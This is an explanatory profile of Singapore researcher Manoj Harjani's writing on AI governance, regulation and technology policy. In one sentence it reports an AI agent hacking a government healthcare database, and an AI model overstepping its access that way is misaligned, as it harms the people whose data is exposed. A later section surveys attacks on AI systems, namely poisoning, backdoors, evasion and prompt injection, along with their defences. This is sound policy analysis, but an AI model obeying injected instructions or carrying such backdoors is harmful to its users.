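# Manoj Harjani on AI governance and technology policy in Singapore and Asia

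## Harjani's career and the Singapore policies behind the work

Manoj Harjani is a policy researcher in Singapore who writes about how governments should handle new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and quantum computing. He is a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school within Nanyang Technological University. Since 2020 he has published mostly short commentaries in RSIS's own series, newspapers and policy magazines. They cover the regulation of AI in Singapore, attacks on AI systems, and the choices open to smaller Asian states while China and the United States compete. Since 2024 he has written more and more about military AI.

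Much of this work is about Singapore, which has no law specifically for AI. The government instead publishes guidance for companies, offers them tools to test their systems, and sets out its own plans for AI in a national strategy.

### From the civil service to RSIS

Harjani studied political science at the National University of Singapore and began his career in the Singapore Public Service. His RSIS profile page, *Mr Manoj Harjani*, lists posts at the Ministry of Trade and Industry and at the Centre for Strategic Futures. There he analysed long-term trends and worked to build up the public sector's skills in scenario planning, the practice of working through several possible futures before making a decision. He was also on a team in the Public Service Division, under the Prime Minister's Office, that led an initiative to improve public servants' digital skills. He later wrote about the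 technology policies of the government he had worked for, and used its foresight methods in that work.

At RSIS he first joined the Future Issues and Technology research cluster, where he helped build the school's research agenda and contacts on science, technology and national security. The earliest RSIS piece on his profile, from June 2020, is about early warning systems after the pandemic. He then moved to the Military Transformations Programme, part of the school's Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), which he now coordinates. RSIS set up the programme in 2003 to study how armed forces develop, adopt and use disruptive technologies. According to RSIS's *Military Transformations Programme*, its researchers study new types of weapons up to 2040, the relative strengths of rival militaries, and governance and norms. Most of Harjani's papers on military AI are about governance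 and norms. He was coordinator by April 2025, when he spoke at *Military AI governance amid geopolitical rivalry* (2025), an event held by ISIS Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur.

### What RSIS publishes

RSIS trains graduate students and advises on policy. In August 2025, 222 students from 21 countries enrolled in its master's programmes, according to its annual review (RSIS, 2026). Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, said in September 2026 that the school's task of giving policymakers deep and candid analysis is never done, as Devaraj (2026) reported in *RSIS must help Singapore stay one step ahead*.

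Harjani has written for two RSIS series, the RSIS Commentaries and the IDSS Papers. Both carry a notice that the authors' views are their own and not an official position. The notice on Phua's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a Commentary, describes that series as a platform for "timely and, where appropriate, policy-relevant commentary". Both series publish frequently, and together they cover subjects from naval escorts to youth radicalisation. By 9 July 2026, the year's numbering had reached 148 for the Commentaries and 78 for the IDSS Papers.

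An IDSS Paper is a policy argument of a few pages. Harjani and Liu (2026) follow the usual format in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, which is about a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. They open with three key takeaways, argue their case under a few subheadings, and link to their sources instead of using footnotes. Their evidence is summit documents, United Nations resolutions and a count of the states that endorsed the latest summit's closing text. They ran no survey and collected no dataset, and the format leaves little room for either. The numbers in such papers also date quickly. Harjani and Liu counted 40 endorsing states in February 2026, but by July Harjani gave the figure as 45 in RSIS's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*.

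His longer work includes a 27-page journal article from 2020, written with Basil C. Bitas, on AI and the rivalry between China and the United States, and a 2024 article in the journal *Asia Policy* on the institutional problems of China's chip industry.

### From 5G to military AI

In 2020 Harjani wrote mainly about the position of smaller countries between American and Chinese technology. He and Shashi Jayakumar wrote in the Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily, about 5G mobile networks and whether countries would have to choose sides over them. That November he turned to Singapore's ambitions in AI. In 2021 he published pieces on privacy and public trust, on facial recognition, and on safety rules for AI trials. He also asked in the online journal East Asia Forum whether the European Union's proposed AI law would suit the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN),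 which works by consensus and cannot legislate for its members.

Between 2022 and early 2024 he wrote more about the hardware and supply chains behind such technologies, covering the contest between the United States and China over chips, the supply chains for quantum technology, and India's plans for 6G networks. In November 2023 he published a paper on adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to manipulate or misuse an AI system so that it fails, causes harm or reveals protected information. He turned to military AI in mid-2024, with a paper in May on the first talks between China and the United States about AI and an article in June on whether it was time for an AI arms control agreement.

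Two papers on military AI governance followed in January 2025, the first of them Harjani's *Military AI Governance in 2024* (2025). The older subjects did not disappear, however. He reviewed Singapore's quantum strategy in June 2025 and returned to its AI regulation that summer. The list of RSIS publications for 2026 contains six IDSS Papers by him up to early July, four of them on military AI:

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Authors, in the order printed |
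|---|---|---|
| 7 January | UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons | Maÿlis Mennesson and Harjani |
| 26 February | Future of the REAIM summits | Harjani and Mei Ching Liu |
| 2 March | Quantum technology in Southeast Asia | Harjani and Kashmiraa Pandit |
| 30 March | International rules for lethal autonomous weapons | Liu and Harjani |
| 25 June | Singapore's defence industrial strategy | Martin Novella and Harjani |
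| 6 July | Expectations for the fourth REAIM summit | Harjani |

Five of the six have a second author, so their arguments are not Harjani's alone. The earlier work may also have unlisted co-authors, because the profile page lists co-authors for articles in outside publications but omits them for RSIS's own series. For example, it lists the 5G commentary without a co-author but credits Jayakumar for the newspaper version.

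### Guidance in place of an AI law

Singapore relies mainly on existing laws against common consumer and societal harms, and supplements them with voluntary frameworks, which are government guidance on AI that companies have no legal duty to follow. Harjani described this approach in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* (2025), an essay for the US magazine Issues in Science and Technology, and doubted that it is sufficient.

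The Model AI Governance Framework came first, in 2019, and gives private companies guidance on the ethical and governance questions that arise when they deploy AI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the sector, and the Personal Data Protection Commission issued a second edition in 2020. In May 2024 the government kept the original framework in place and added a companion document on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

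In January 2026 Singapore published a further framework, for AI agents. An agent is a system that can plan and take actions on a user's behalf, such as updating a customer database or making a payment. A chatbot that makes a mistake gives a wrong answer, whereas an agent may already have sent the money. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, names unauthorised or erroneous actions as a new risk. It adds that people tend to over-trust an automated system that has worked well in the past, a tendency known as automation bias. (The ministry dates the original framework to 2020, the year of the second edition.)

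IMDA's advice on agents covers four areas:

- Before deployment, a company should choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.
- It should fix the significant points at which a human must approve what the agent does.
- It should apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, for example baseline tests and a list of the services that the agent may use.
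- It should inform and train the people who will use the agent.

The framework applies to companies that build agents and to those that buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Whether or not a company follows the framework, general laws apply to any harm its agent causes.

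The ministry called the text a living document, and IMDA revised it within four months. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that Version 1.5, of 20 May 2026, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving Google, Tencent and others. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new material covers topics including multi-agent systems and agents supplied by third parties. A legislature could hardly revise a law that quickly. But the case studies show only how some companies have applied the guidance, not how many others follow it.

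### What AI Verify tests

Written guidance leaves open how a company can check its own system. In 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify for this purpose, a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit. Companies use it to assess an AI system against 11 ethics principles, which include transparency, explainability, safety, security, robustness and fairness. The software runs technical tests for three of them:

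- fairness, or whether the system treats groups of people differently without good reason;
- explainability, or whether people can work out what drove a given output; and
- robustness, or whether the system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or degraded.

A result is therefore evidence about one system under the conditions of the test. It gives a customer or manager firmer evidence than a company's assurance that it takes ethics seriously. However, the software tests do not cover the other eight principles, which include safety and security, so a system could do well on all three tests and still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker. A missing result reveals little, since companies do not have to use AI Verify.

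The original version covered what officials call traditional AI, such as systems that classify or predict. The government has since extended it to generative AI, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy* page. The same page describes Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Moonshot combines benchmarking, which scores a model on standard tasks, with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

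Singapore launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The pilot aimed to establish best practices for the technical testing of generative AI applications, the products that companies build on top of a model. A bank's chatbot, for example, can go wrong because of the bank's own data or instructions even if the underlying model has tested well. The pilot did not create a licence or a duty to test. IMDA has since published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and said in January 2026 that it was preparing guidelines for testing agents.

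### The two national strategies

The National AI Strategy (NAIS) sets out what the government intends to do to develop AI and spread its use, while the frameworks give companies guidance on using AI responsibly. The Model AI Governance Framework came out in 2019, and the first NAIS followed later that year. Lawrence Wong, now prime minister, launched the strategy's replacement, NAIS 2.0, in December 2023.

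The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) has two goals. "Excellence" means building a few areas of strength in AI, and "empowerment" means equipping people and businesses to use AI with confidence. The plan divides the work among ten "enablers", such as industry, research, talent, data and computing power, and lists 15 actions for the following three to five years. The more specific actions include raising the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, attracting companies' AI centres of excellence, and creating a physical site where people working on AI could meet. Governance comes under the "trusted environment" enabler, one part of a plan concerned mostly with growth.

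Most of the money comes through Singapore's five-year research plans. In *Singapore's AI Governance Approach* (2026), a chapter for a volume on AI governance in the Indo-Pacific, Harjani gives the budget for 2026 to 2030 as S$37 billion (US$29 billion). This covers research, innovation and enterprise of every kind. The government has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research and talent from 2025 to 2030.

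NAIS 2.0 is still in force, with changes. In February 2026 the government set up a National AI Council under the prime minister, and in May it issued ten refreshed priorities, one for each enabler. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) leads with national "AI Missions" in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare. The ministry promises to do more to manage risks sector by sector and to expand capacity for testing and safety work, but it does not announce a general AI law. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, the minister presented the changes as a refresh that builds on experience with NAIS 2.0.

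Officials can point to some progress on the 2023 actions, such as the more than 70 companies that have opened AI centres of excellence in Singapore. But a country can have many such centres without producing successful AI firms of its own. Harjani notes in the same chapter, citing data from the research firm PitchBook, that Singapore produced no AI "unicorn", a start-up worth at least US$1 billion, between 2023 and 2025. He expects that a future NAIS 3.0 may have different objectives.

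## Should Singapore replace voluntary AI guidance with law?

Harjani has answered this question differently at different times. In September 2021, he and a co-author called for AI safety legislation. In essays from 2025 and 2026, he doubted that Singapore's usual methods would be enough, but he did not propose a law or explain the difference. The government has long preferred voluntary guidance, though in May 2026 it said it was assessing whether a general AI law was needed.

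### Talent and investment in 2020

Harjani's first text on Singapore's AI plans was about economic strategy. In November 2020, a year after the government issued the first NAIS, Harjani, Dymples Leong and Teo Yi-Ling (2020) argued in *Artificial intelligence* that the pandemic and growing rivalry between China and the United States had upended the conditions in which the strategy had to work. They concluded that Singapore must re-evaluate how it would attract foreign talent and investment.

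Investment has continued. In May 2026 the Singapore government's *NAIS update* listed plans by Amazon Web Services to invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations by 2028 and by Microsoft to invest S$7 billion by 2029. Skilled people are harder to find. Harjani's 2026 chapter on Singapore cites a survey by the recruitment company ManpowerGroup, in which employers there named AI development and AI literacy as the hardest skills to hire for.

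### The 2021 argument for legislation

Harjani and Hawyee Auyong, an independent researcher, called for a law in *Singapore's AI 'Living Lab'* (2021), a commentary for RSIS. Earlier that year, the EU had published its draft AI law, and in the same week the US Federal Trade Commission had told companies that existing bans on unfair, deceptive or discriminatory practices applied to their AI systems. Singapore's government wanted the country to be a "living laboratory", where companies would develop and test AI applications for later export. Harjani and Auyong argued that, for this plan, Singapore needed its own AI safety regulations.

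Their first reason was trade. Singapore's home market is small, so its AI companies have to sell abroad, and in the EU and the United States they would have to meet local safety rules. Harjani and Auyong added that countries leading in AI could use such rules as non-tariff barriers, which keep out foreign products without a customs duty.

They also worried about public trust. A Pew survey between October 2019 and March 2020 had found that 72% of respondents in Singapore thought the development of AI was good for society, but they argued that one harmful system could turn people against a whole class of technology. They gave the example of facial recognition, which Singapore had just introduced for logging in to government services. People might react very differently to cameras that analysed their emotions without their consent.

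Singapore had only the Model AI Governance Framework to address these risks, and companies could ignore it. Harjani and Auyong thought voluntary guidance sensible while a technology is new, but wrote that Singapore "may be fast approaching the point" where it needed legislation or regulation. They compared AI with food. Consumers trust food because the state sets and enforces safety standards, and Singapore's strict standards have also helped its food manufacturers sell abroad. AI safety rules might do the same for AI companies.

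The comparison shows how regulation can help an industry as well as burden it. But a food inspector can check a sample against a known limit for a contaminant, and few such limits exist for AI. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government would mandate content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, MDDI (2026) similarly replied that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing.

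The Pew figure is weaker support. It shows that Singapore had goodwill to lose, but that goodwill existed without an AI law. There is also little sign of a backlash since. *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which more than 67% of respondents had used generative AI, and 69% of those users described the experience as positive. The survey had only 210 respondents, too few to settle the matter.

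### Exports and foreign rules by late 2026

Harjani and Auyong were right about Europe, where the EU's AI Act came into force in 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk, as the draft did. In *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, Chee (2026) explains that from late 2027, high-risk systems sold in the EU, such as software that ranks job applicants, will have to keep activity logs and meet high standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

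The United States, by contrast, still has no comprehensive national AI law, and the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop state laws from hampering innovation. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one that does not mention discrimination. Exporters to the United States do face the FTC and other authorities, which apply general laws to software, but this was already true in 2021. The export argument for a Singapore law therefore now rests mostly on the European market.

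The argument is incomplete even for companies that sell in Europe. A Singapore company that sells a recruitment tool in Germany must meet the EU's requirements whether or not Singapore has its own law. A domestic law would help the company if it prepared the company for those requirements, or if European authorities accepted Singapore's certificates. Harjani and Auyong did not discuss this kind of mutual recognition. Firms that sell only in Asia would bear the costs of a European-style law without the benefit.

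Exporters might gain more from shared technical standards. Singapore is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, which the Singapore government says would be the first global standard for testing generative AI. A company could then show the same test results to customers in several countries.

### Three gaps in the rules

Harjani and Auyong also identified three gaps in Singapore's rules. This part of their argument does not depend on foreign markets and has held up better.

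The first gap was off-the-shelf software. The Model AI Governance Framework deliberately left out ordinary products that suppliers later update with AI features, and a company could start using AI this way without deciding to. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, has now addressed this gap in finance. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that, under guidelines MAS issued in October 2026, financial institutions are accountable for the AI in their services, even if a third party developed or operates it.

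The second was liability for harm that nobody intended. Harjani and Auyong cited the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, which had seen a need for the law to define acceptable conduct rather than leave the courts to establish it case by case. Singapore still leaves most of this to the courts. It has no product liability law, so an injured person must sue for breach of contract, in tort, or under general statutes such as the Sale of Goods Act, as Allen and colleagues explain. An MP has asked whether the government is considering AI-specific liability or strict liability, under which a company would have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care. In reply, MDDI pointed to its voluntary framework for generative AI and to existing laws against online harms.

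Finally, Singapore had no system for classifying AI by its potential for harm. Harjani and Auyong suggested looking at the EU's approach, partly because it could calm fears about innovation. If a law specifies which systems are high-risk, the makers of spam filters know that it doesn't apply to them. Singapore still has no general classification. In July 2026 the MP Alex Yeo asked what thresholds would lead the government to regulate a high-risk use. MDDI (2026) replied that the decision depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. Those are reasonable criteria for officials, but a company could not use them to predict whether it will face a new rule.

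### The 2025 essay

When Harjani returned to the subject in Issues in Science and Technology in the summer of 2025, he treated a single AI law as one option among several. Brazil and South Korea had followed the EU, China had chosen narrower rules such as mandatory labels on AI-generated content, and many countries, including Singapore, relied on existing laws. His doubts about Singapore's approach concerned the riskier applications.

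He gave Singapore credit for its standing abroad. In 2023 it joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. It launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot at the Paris summit in February 2025. Two months later it brought together more than 100 AI safety experts from 11 countries to write the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for technical safety research. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers have since updated the list, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore updates national AI strategy with sector missions and stronger governance*. These activities make Singapore a useful host and partner, but they place no duties on companies there.

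Harjani saw three challenges for Singapore. One was staying open to both Chinese and American technology while the two countries cut themselves off from each other. Another was dealing with the social costs of AI at home. DBS, the country's largest bank, announced in February 2025 that it would cut some 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years as it adopted AI. The bank expected to create 1,000 new AI-related jobs, but Harjani doubted that the displaced workers could easily move into them. A safety law of the kind he had wanted in 2021 would hardly help these workers, because they lose their jobs when the bank's AI works well.

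The third challenge was the safety and reliability of AI systems, on which his emphasis had reversed. In 2021 he and Auyong urged policymakers to look beyond malicious actors, at the harm AI can do even when it works as intended. In 2025 he complained that the debate was mostly about unintentional harm, such as bias, and too little about deliberate misuse and manipulation. One remedy he suggested was to extend existing cybersecurity rules to AI, which would not require a new AI statute.

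Harjani wrote that Singapore was unlikely to stay "pretty relaxed" about regulation, a phrase he took from a Bloomberg interviewer. He advised watching other countries and continuing to refine policy, a much weaker demand than the one in 2021. Washington's retreat from regulation might explain the change, or the 2021 demand may have come more from Auyong than from Harjani, but it is unclear from the essay which explanation is right.

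### The government's case for a light touch

In an interview at Davos in January 2025, Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said the country had an elaborate code of conduct for AI and kept regulation very light so that it could adapt as the technology changed.

Officials have since given a fuller defence, arguing first that general laws already cover many AI risks. An employer who uses AI to choose staff will have to comply with the Workplace Fairness Act once it takes effect, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. Where the government found a gap, it passed a narrow law. MDDI gives the example of the ban on manipulated content that misrepresents candidates during elections.

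In the strategy update, the Singapore government also presents voluntary guidance as a trial, saying it has found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks before it legislates. Singapore can wait longer than most countries because its government can pass a law quickly once it decides to. Allen and colleagues consider this an important difference from places where legislation is slower and more contested.

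But a trial should have a criterion for ending it, and the government has not given one. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no condition, and said it would keep monitoring how sectors use agents and adjust the framework as necessary.

The pressure grew that autumn, after an OpenAI agent hacked into a national healthcare database in Australia. Tan (2026) reports in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that this was the first known case of an AI hacking a government network. Ministers told Singapore's parliament in October that no government agency there had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent. They said existing rules applied to agents and that they were reviewing how to strengthen those rules.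 On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, said the government was working with industry, regulators and international partners on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for AI policy, has made an argument close to Harjani and Auyong's from 2021. In September 2026 she compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations give passengers the confidence to board. "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI," she wrote, as quoted by Lee (2026) in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. Like Harjani and Auyong, she treats enforced safety rules as helping an industry grow. They thought in 2021 that the time for such rules might be near, but five years later she wrote that the safeguards still needed more research and testing.

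### A reply from Singapore Management University

The director of the Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University responded to the 2025 essay in *A Difficult Act to Maintain*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The director argued that light regulation is a political and economic choice, not simply a way to stay flexible, because it strengthens Singapore's place in the digital economy by easing flows of capital and technology instead of governing them more directly. It also leaves market actors to build most of the infrastructure.

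Harjani also rejected the belief that innovation needs protection from government. American defence spending and East Asian industrial policy did much to create the AI and chip industries, and Singapore's position owes much to state investment. However, this history does not show that regulation is harmless to innovation, because funding research is different from restricting products.

The reply's most practical suggestion is that Singapore may need to "harden" its rules sector by sector as companies deploy AI on an industrial scale. Finance has since moved in that direction. The MAS guidelines apply to every financial institution and every type of AI, and take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They require clear accountability for AI risks and controls throughout a system's life, in proportion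 to the risk. They are supervisory expectations, not a statute, but banks have strong reasons to follow their supervisor's guidelines. Allen and colleagues call arrangements like this "quasi-regulation", in which a government influences businesses to comply without passing formal rules.

Other areas remain softer. Singapore's new transparency guidelines for chatbots, for example, are only what MDDI calls a voluntary baseline.

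### Resources, flexibility and a third strategy

Harjani's most recent text on the subject is his chapter in *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), edited by Karthik Nachiappan. He starts with Singapore's successes, such as ranking seventh among 195 countries in an index of governments' readiness for AI, and then discusses shortages that S$37 billion of public research funding cannot easily fix. Land, energy and water are scarce enough that the government stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022. Technical talent and successful AI start-ups are also scarce. The government plans to train 100,000 workers to use AI in their own fields, but Harjani notes that such plans are hard to design while companies are still finding out what AI is good for.

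An AI safety law would not relieve any of these shortages. The chapter is more relevant to regulation where Harjani discusses social harms, including deepfakes and an AI-driven disinformation campaign against Prime Minister Lawrence Wong on YouTube in February 2026. He notes that Singapore has not followed Australia in banning social media for children under 16, and says such bans are no easy solution.

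Harjani mainly recommends flexibility. He argues that Singapore has relied on methods that worked in other industries, and that its traditional strengths may not be enough this time. His argument is plausible, but his advice is hard to test because the government also defends its voluntary frameworks as flexible. He does not make clear in the chapter whether he would support an AI statute, oppose one or prefer to wait.

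Harjani wrote that a NAIS 3.0 may have different objectives. He probably wrote this before the May strategy update, because the latest sources he cites date from early March 2026. He also does not mention February's National AI Council. The council and the update changed the strategy less than he anticipated a third version would. The government kept its vision and all ten enablers, but renamed one. The main additions were the council and the AI missions, whose four sectors produce about 40% of Singapore's GDP.

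But the update went further on legislation than Harjani's chapter did. The Singapore government wrote that its governance work "includes assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation", meaning a law that applies across all sectors. It added that it would not hesitate to legislate where necessary and effective. In January 2025, Allen and colleagues had seen no sign that such a law was coming soon.

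## Attacks on AI systems and the use of foresight

Harjani's 2025 complaint that policymakers pay too little attention to the deliberate misuse of AI goes back to a November 2023 paper he wrote with Shantanu Sharma, then a senior analyst in RSIS's Cyber and Homeland Defence Programme. In *Adversarial Attacks*, Harjani and Sharma (2023) called such attacks an existential threat to AI itself, rather than to humanity. They worried that AI would stop advancing, and that people would hesitate to adopt it, if nobody could protect AI systems from manipulation.

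### Five types of attack

Harjani and Sharma describe five main types of attack on AI systems. Poisoning and backdooring usually happen while a developer is building a model, and the other three target a model already in use.

- Poisoning corrupts the data that a model learns from, or the feedback that guides its training, so that its predictions get worse. In 2016 users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, manipulated it into making offensive statements.
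- Backdooring plants a hidden flaw. The model works normally until it receives a particular input, the trigger, so ordinary testing will probably miss the flaw.
- Evasion alters the input and leaves the model alone, so that the model mistakes something harmful for something harmless. A security researcher got malicious attachments past Google's AI-based detection system in this way.
- Membership inference uses a model's outputs to work out whose data it was trained on. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, this would reveal a diagnosis.
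- Model extraction recreates a company's proprietary model by analysing its outputs.

The paper mistakenly classifies prompt injection as a form of data poisoning. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. The training data stays the same. Tay was a different case because it kept learning from what users typed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks, classifies poisoning as an attack on training and prompt injection as an attack on a model in use. Cleaning the training data therefore doesn't protect a model against instructions that arrive later.

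Harjani and Sharma also write that poisoning requires access to the model. Their own example of Tay contradicts this, because its users could only chat with it.

### What the defences cost

Adversarial training is a defence against evasion. The developer adds manipulated examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. The developer has to find examples that fool the current model and repeat the search as the model changes, which takes a lot of computing power. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the model learns to ignore fine details that attackers can exploit but that are often useful. The method works less well when training data is scarce.

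Differential privacy is a defence against membership inference. It limits how much a trained model can depend on any one person's data. In its basic form, if M is the training method, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, then for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much privacy a person can lose, so a smaller budget protects people better. If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so an attacker learns almost nothing about whether that person was in the data. If ε is 5, the result could be 148 times as likely. Harjani and Sharma mistakenly call the budget an upper limit on the level of privacy required.

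Developers usually meet the limit by capping each record's influence on training and adding random noise. The noise hardly affects patterns that appear in thousands of records, but it can hide patterns that appear in only a few. Complex tasks often depend on those rarer patterns, and Harjani and Sharma found that the trade-off between privacy and usefulness was still poor for such tasks.

### The remedies proposed

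Most of their proposals are modest. In the short term, they want people who design and deploy AI to have better teaching materials on attacks, especially in the public sector and essential infrastructure. They also want developers to "sanitise" data and models by looking for and removing malicious material, and to protect both with ordinary cybersecurity. Regulators could set up procedures for identifying risks in critical applications, and companies could use red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws).

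Over the longer term, they call for more research and for technical benchmarks and standards. They expected this work to lag behind the attackers.

### Testing the argument

Harjani and Sharma claim that attacks arguably pose a greater threat than unintentional harms such as bias, because few effective defences exist and leading AI companies give the problem too few resources. These are good reasons to think the threat is neglected, but they don't show that it is greater. They also write that unintentional harm "may or may not materialise", but in 2021 Harjani and another co-author had written that AI systems working correctly had already produced discriminatory and unfair outcomes.

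The paper also says that the dangers of highly advanced AI "can only materialise if such systems cannot withstand" attacks. "Cannot" is probably a mistake for "can", because the point of the passage is that attacks could stop AI before it becomes so advanced. However, an AI system does not have to resist manipulation to be dangerous. A system that ran part of a power grid would be more dangerous if outsiders could easily take control of it. The sentence as printed is no better, since a well-protected system can also cause harm through its own errors.

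Much of the paper's evidence comes from studies published between 2019 and 2022, before chatbots were widely used. More recent work is also pessimistic about defences. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety research, argues that testing against a fixed standard gives developers a false sense of security that lasts only until conditions change or a new attack appears.

However, Anthropic, a leading AI company, has published research on backdoors and poisoning, so at least one such company is putting resources into the problem. Harjani and Sharma said this was not happening in 2023.

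Their prediction about adoption has been less accurate. More than a billion people now use AI, although nobody has solved the problem of attacks. Singapore's financial regulator has responded to AI's risks by issuing guidelines on how banks should use it, not by telling them to wait. Attacks may have kept AI out of some sensitive uses, but they have not stopped its general spread.

In his 2025 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Harjani reversed the relationship, arguing that growing adoption creates vulnerability to attacks. If AI controls vehicles or decides whom to let into a building, fooling it could have dire economic, social and safety consequences. This version of the argument fits the evidence better, and it makes rising adoption a reason for governments to act.

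### Two futures for AI, as seen in 2021

Harjani has also written about how governments should prepare for developments they cannot predict. This is the purpose of strategic foresight, the structured study of several possible futures to improve present decisions. Forecasting means estimating how likely an event is, while foresight means considering what a government would do if it happened. *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a Singapore government book on the subject, describes foresight as an ability people can learn with practice. In Singapore, scenario planning began in the defence ministry in the 1980s and spread to the wider civil service in the 1990s, according to a presentation by Ho (2025).

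Harjani and Teo Yi-Ling considered two futures for AI in *The Paradox of Scaling AI* (2021), a commentary for RSIS. The paradox was that as AI spread, people discovered more obstacles to its further growth, such as biased output and models' growing need for computing power. These obstacles might lead to another "AI winter", a period in which investment and research decline, or they might make people pay attention to the faults of existing systems.

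They saw signs of a partial slowdown, which they called a "winter by stealth". Companies kept innovating but withdrew or re-examined applications with obviously bad effects. Meta had shut down facial recognition on Facebook, for example, and Twitter had offered rewards to people who found bias in its image-cropping tool.

Harjani's research cluster was still asking about an AI winter in July 2022, at the webinar that RSIS summarised in *Obstacles to Scaling Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The winter did not come, and investment grew enormously after ChatGPT appeared that November. This does not refute Harjani and Teo, who had left the question open, but neither of the futures they described included a boom in which the faults remained.

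They said more firmly that the world was "a considerable distance" from AI that could scale itself, that is, improve and expand without people doing most of the work. That distance has shrunk quickly. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and although people still direct the research there, far less of the work depends on them than in 2021.

The commentary's advice on trust holds up better today than its view of the technology. Harjani and Teo warned of "trust-washing", in which completing a checklist makes a company's system look more trustworthy than it is. They wanted companies to assess ethics throughout development, because the money has already been spent by the time of a final audit. Panellists at the 2022 webinar agreed that changes cost less during design than after deployment.

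Harjani and Teo also wanted governments to set clear standards for the AI they fund and buy, and to add safety regulations similar to the EU's draft law. Three months earlier, in September 2021, Harjani had called for legislation with a different co-author, Hawyee Auyong. Because Harjani supported similar rules with both co-authors, the earlier call is less likely to have come mainly from Auyong.

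They doubted that Singapore's spending matched its ambitions. AI projects made up only about 13% of the government's 2021 technology procurement budget, or S$500 million of S$3.8 billion. The government later funded AI research and talent, but that funding is not procurement, so it does not show how far the gap has closed.

### Antifragility

The other idea Harjani has brought to policy is antifragility, which comes from the writer and investor Nassim Nicholas Taleb. A fragile system breaks under a shock, a resilient one recovers, and an antifragile one improves because of it.

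Harjani and Tan Ming Hui, a colleague at RSIS, applied the idea to the pandemic in *The COVID-19 Endgame* (2021), an article for The Diplomat. They treated lockdowns as a resilience measure, because the aim was to return to normal. But a lockdown that protects hospitals can damage the economy, so resilience in one system may weaken another. Lockdowns also leave a country with much the same weaknesses when the next crisis comes. They suggested antifragility as a complement to resilience.

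Their clearest policy example is computer chips. In 2020 the United States put SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, on a trade blacklist, so its American suppliers needed licences to export to it. China responded by working harder to make its own chips, and both houses of Congress passed bills to support American production. In *Can an Antifragile Mindset Help Reframe the China-US Tech Rivalry?* (2022), Harjani and Tan argued that the rivalry could leave both countries with more capacity and less exposure to future shocks in the long term.

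The example also shows how hard the idea is to apply. Harjani and Tan do not compare China's chip industry with what it would have become without the restrictions, which would be necessary to know whether China gained from them. They praise both countries for reducing their dependence on each other but call decoupling, the separation of the two economies, destructive, and they do not say at what point reduced dependence becomes decoupling.

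Harjani and Tan had acknowledged in 2021 that part of the problem is the difficulty of measuring both resilience and antifragility. Some scholars argue that there are few real antifragile systems and that resilient ones already share the features Taleb describes. Harjani and Tan called for a framework that would combine the two ideas in a measurable way. RSIS published their policy report *Applying Antifragility to Policymaking* in March 2024.

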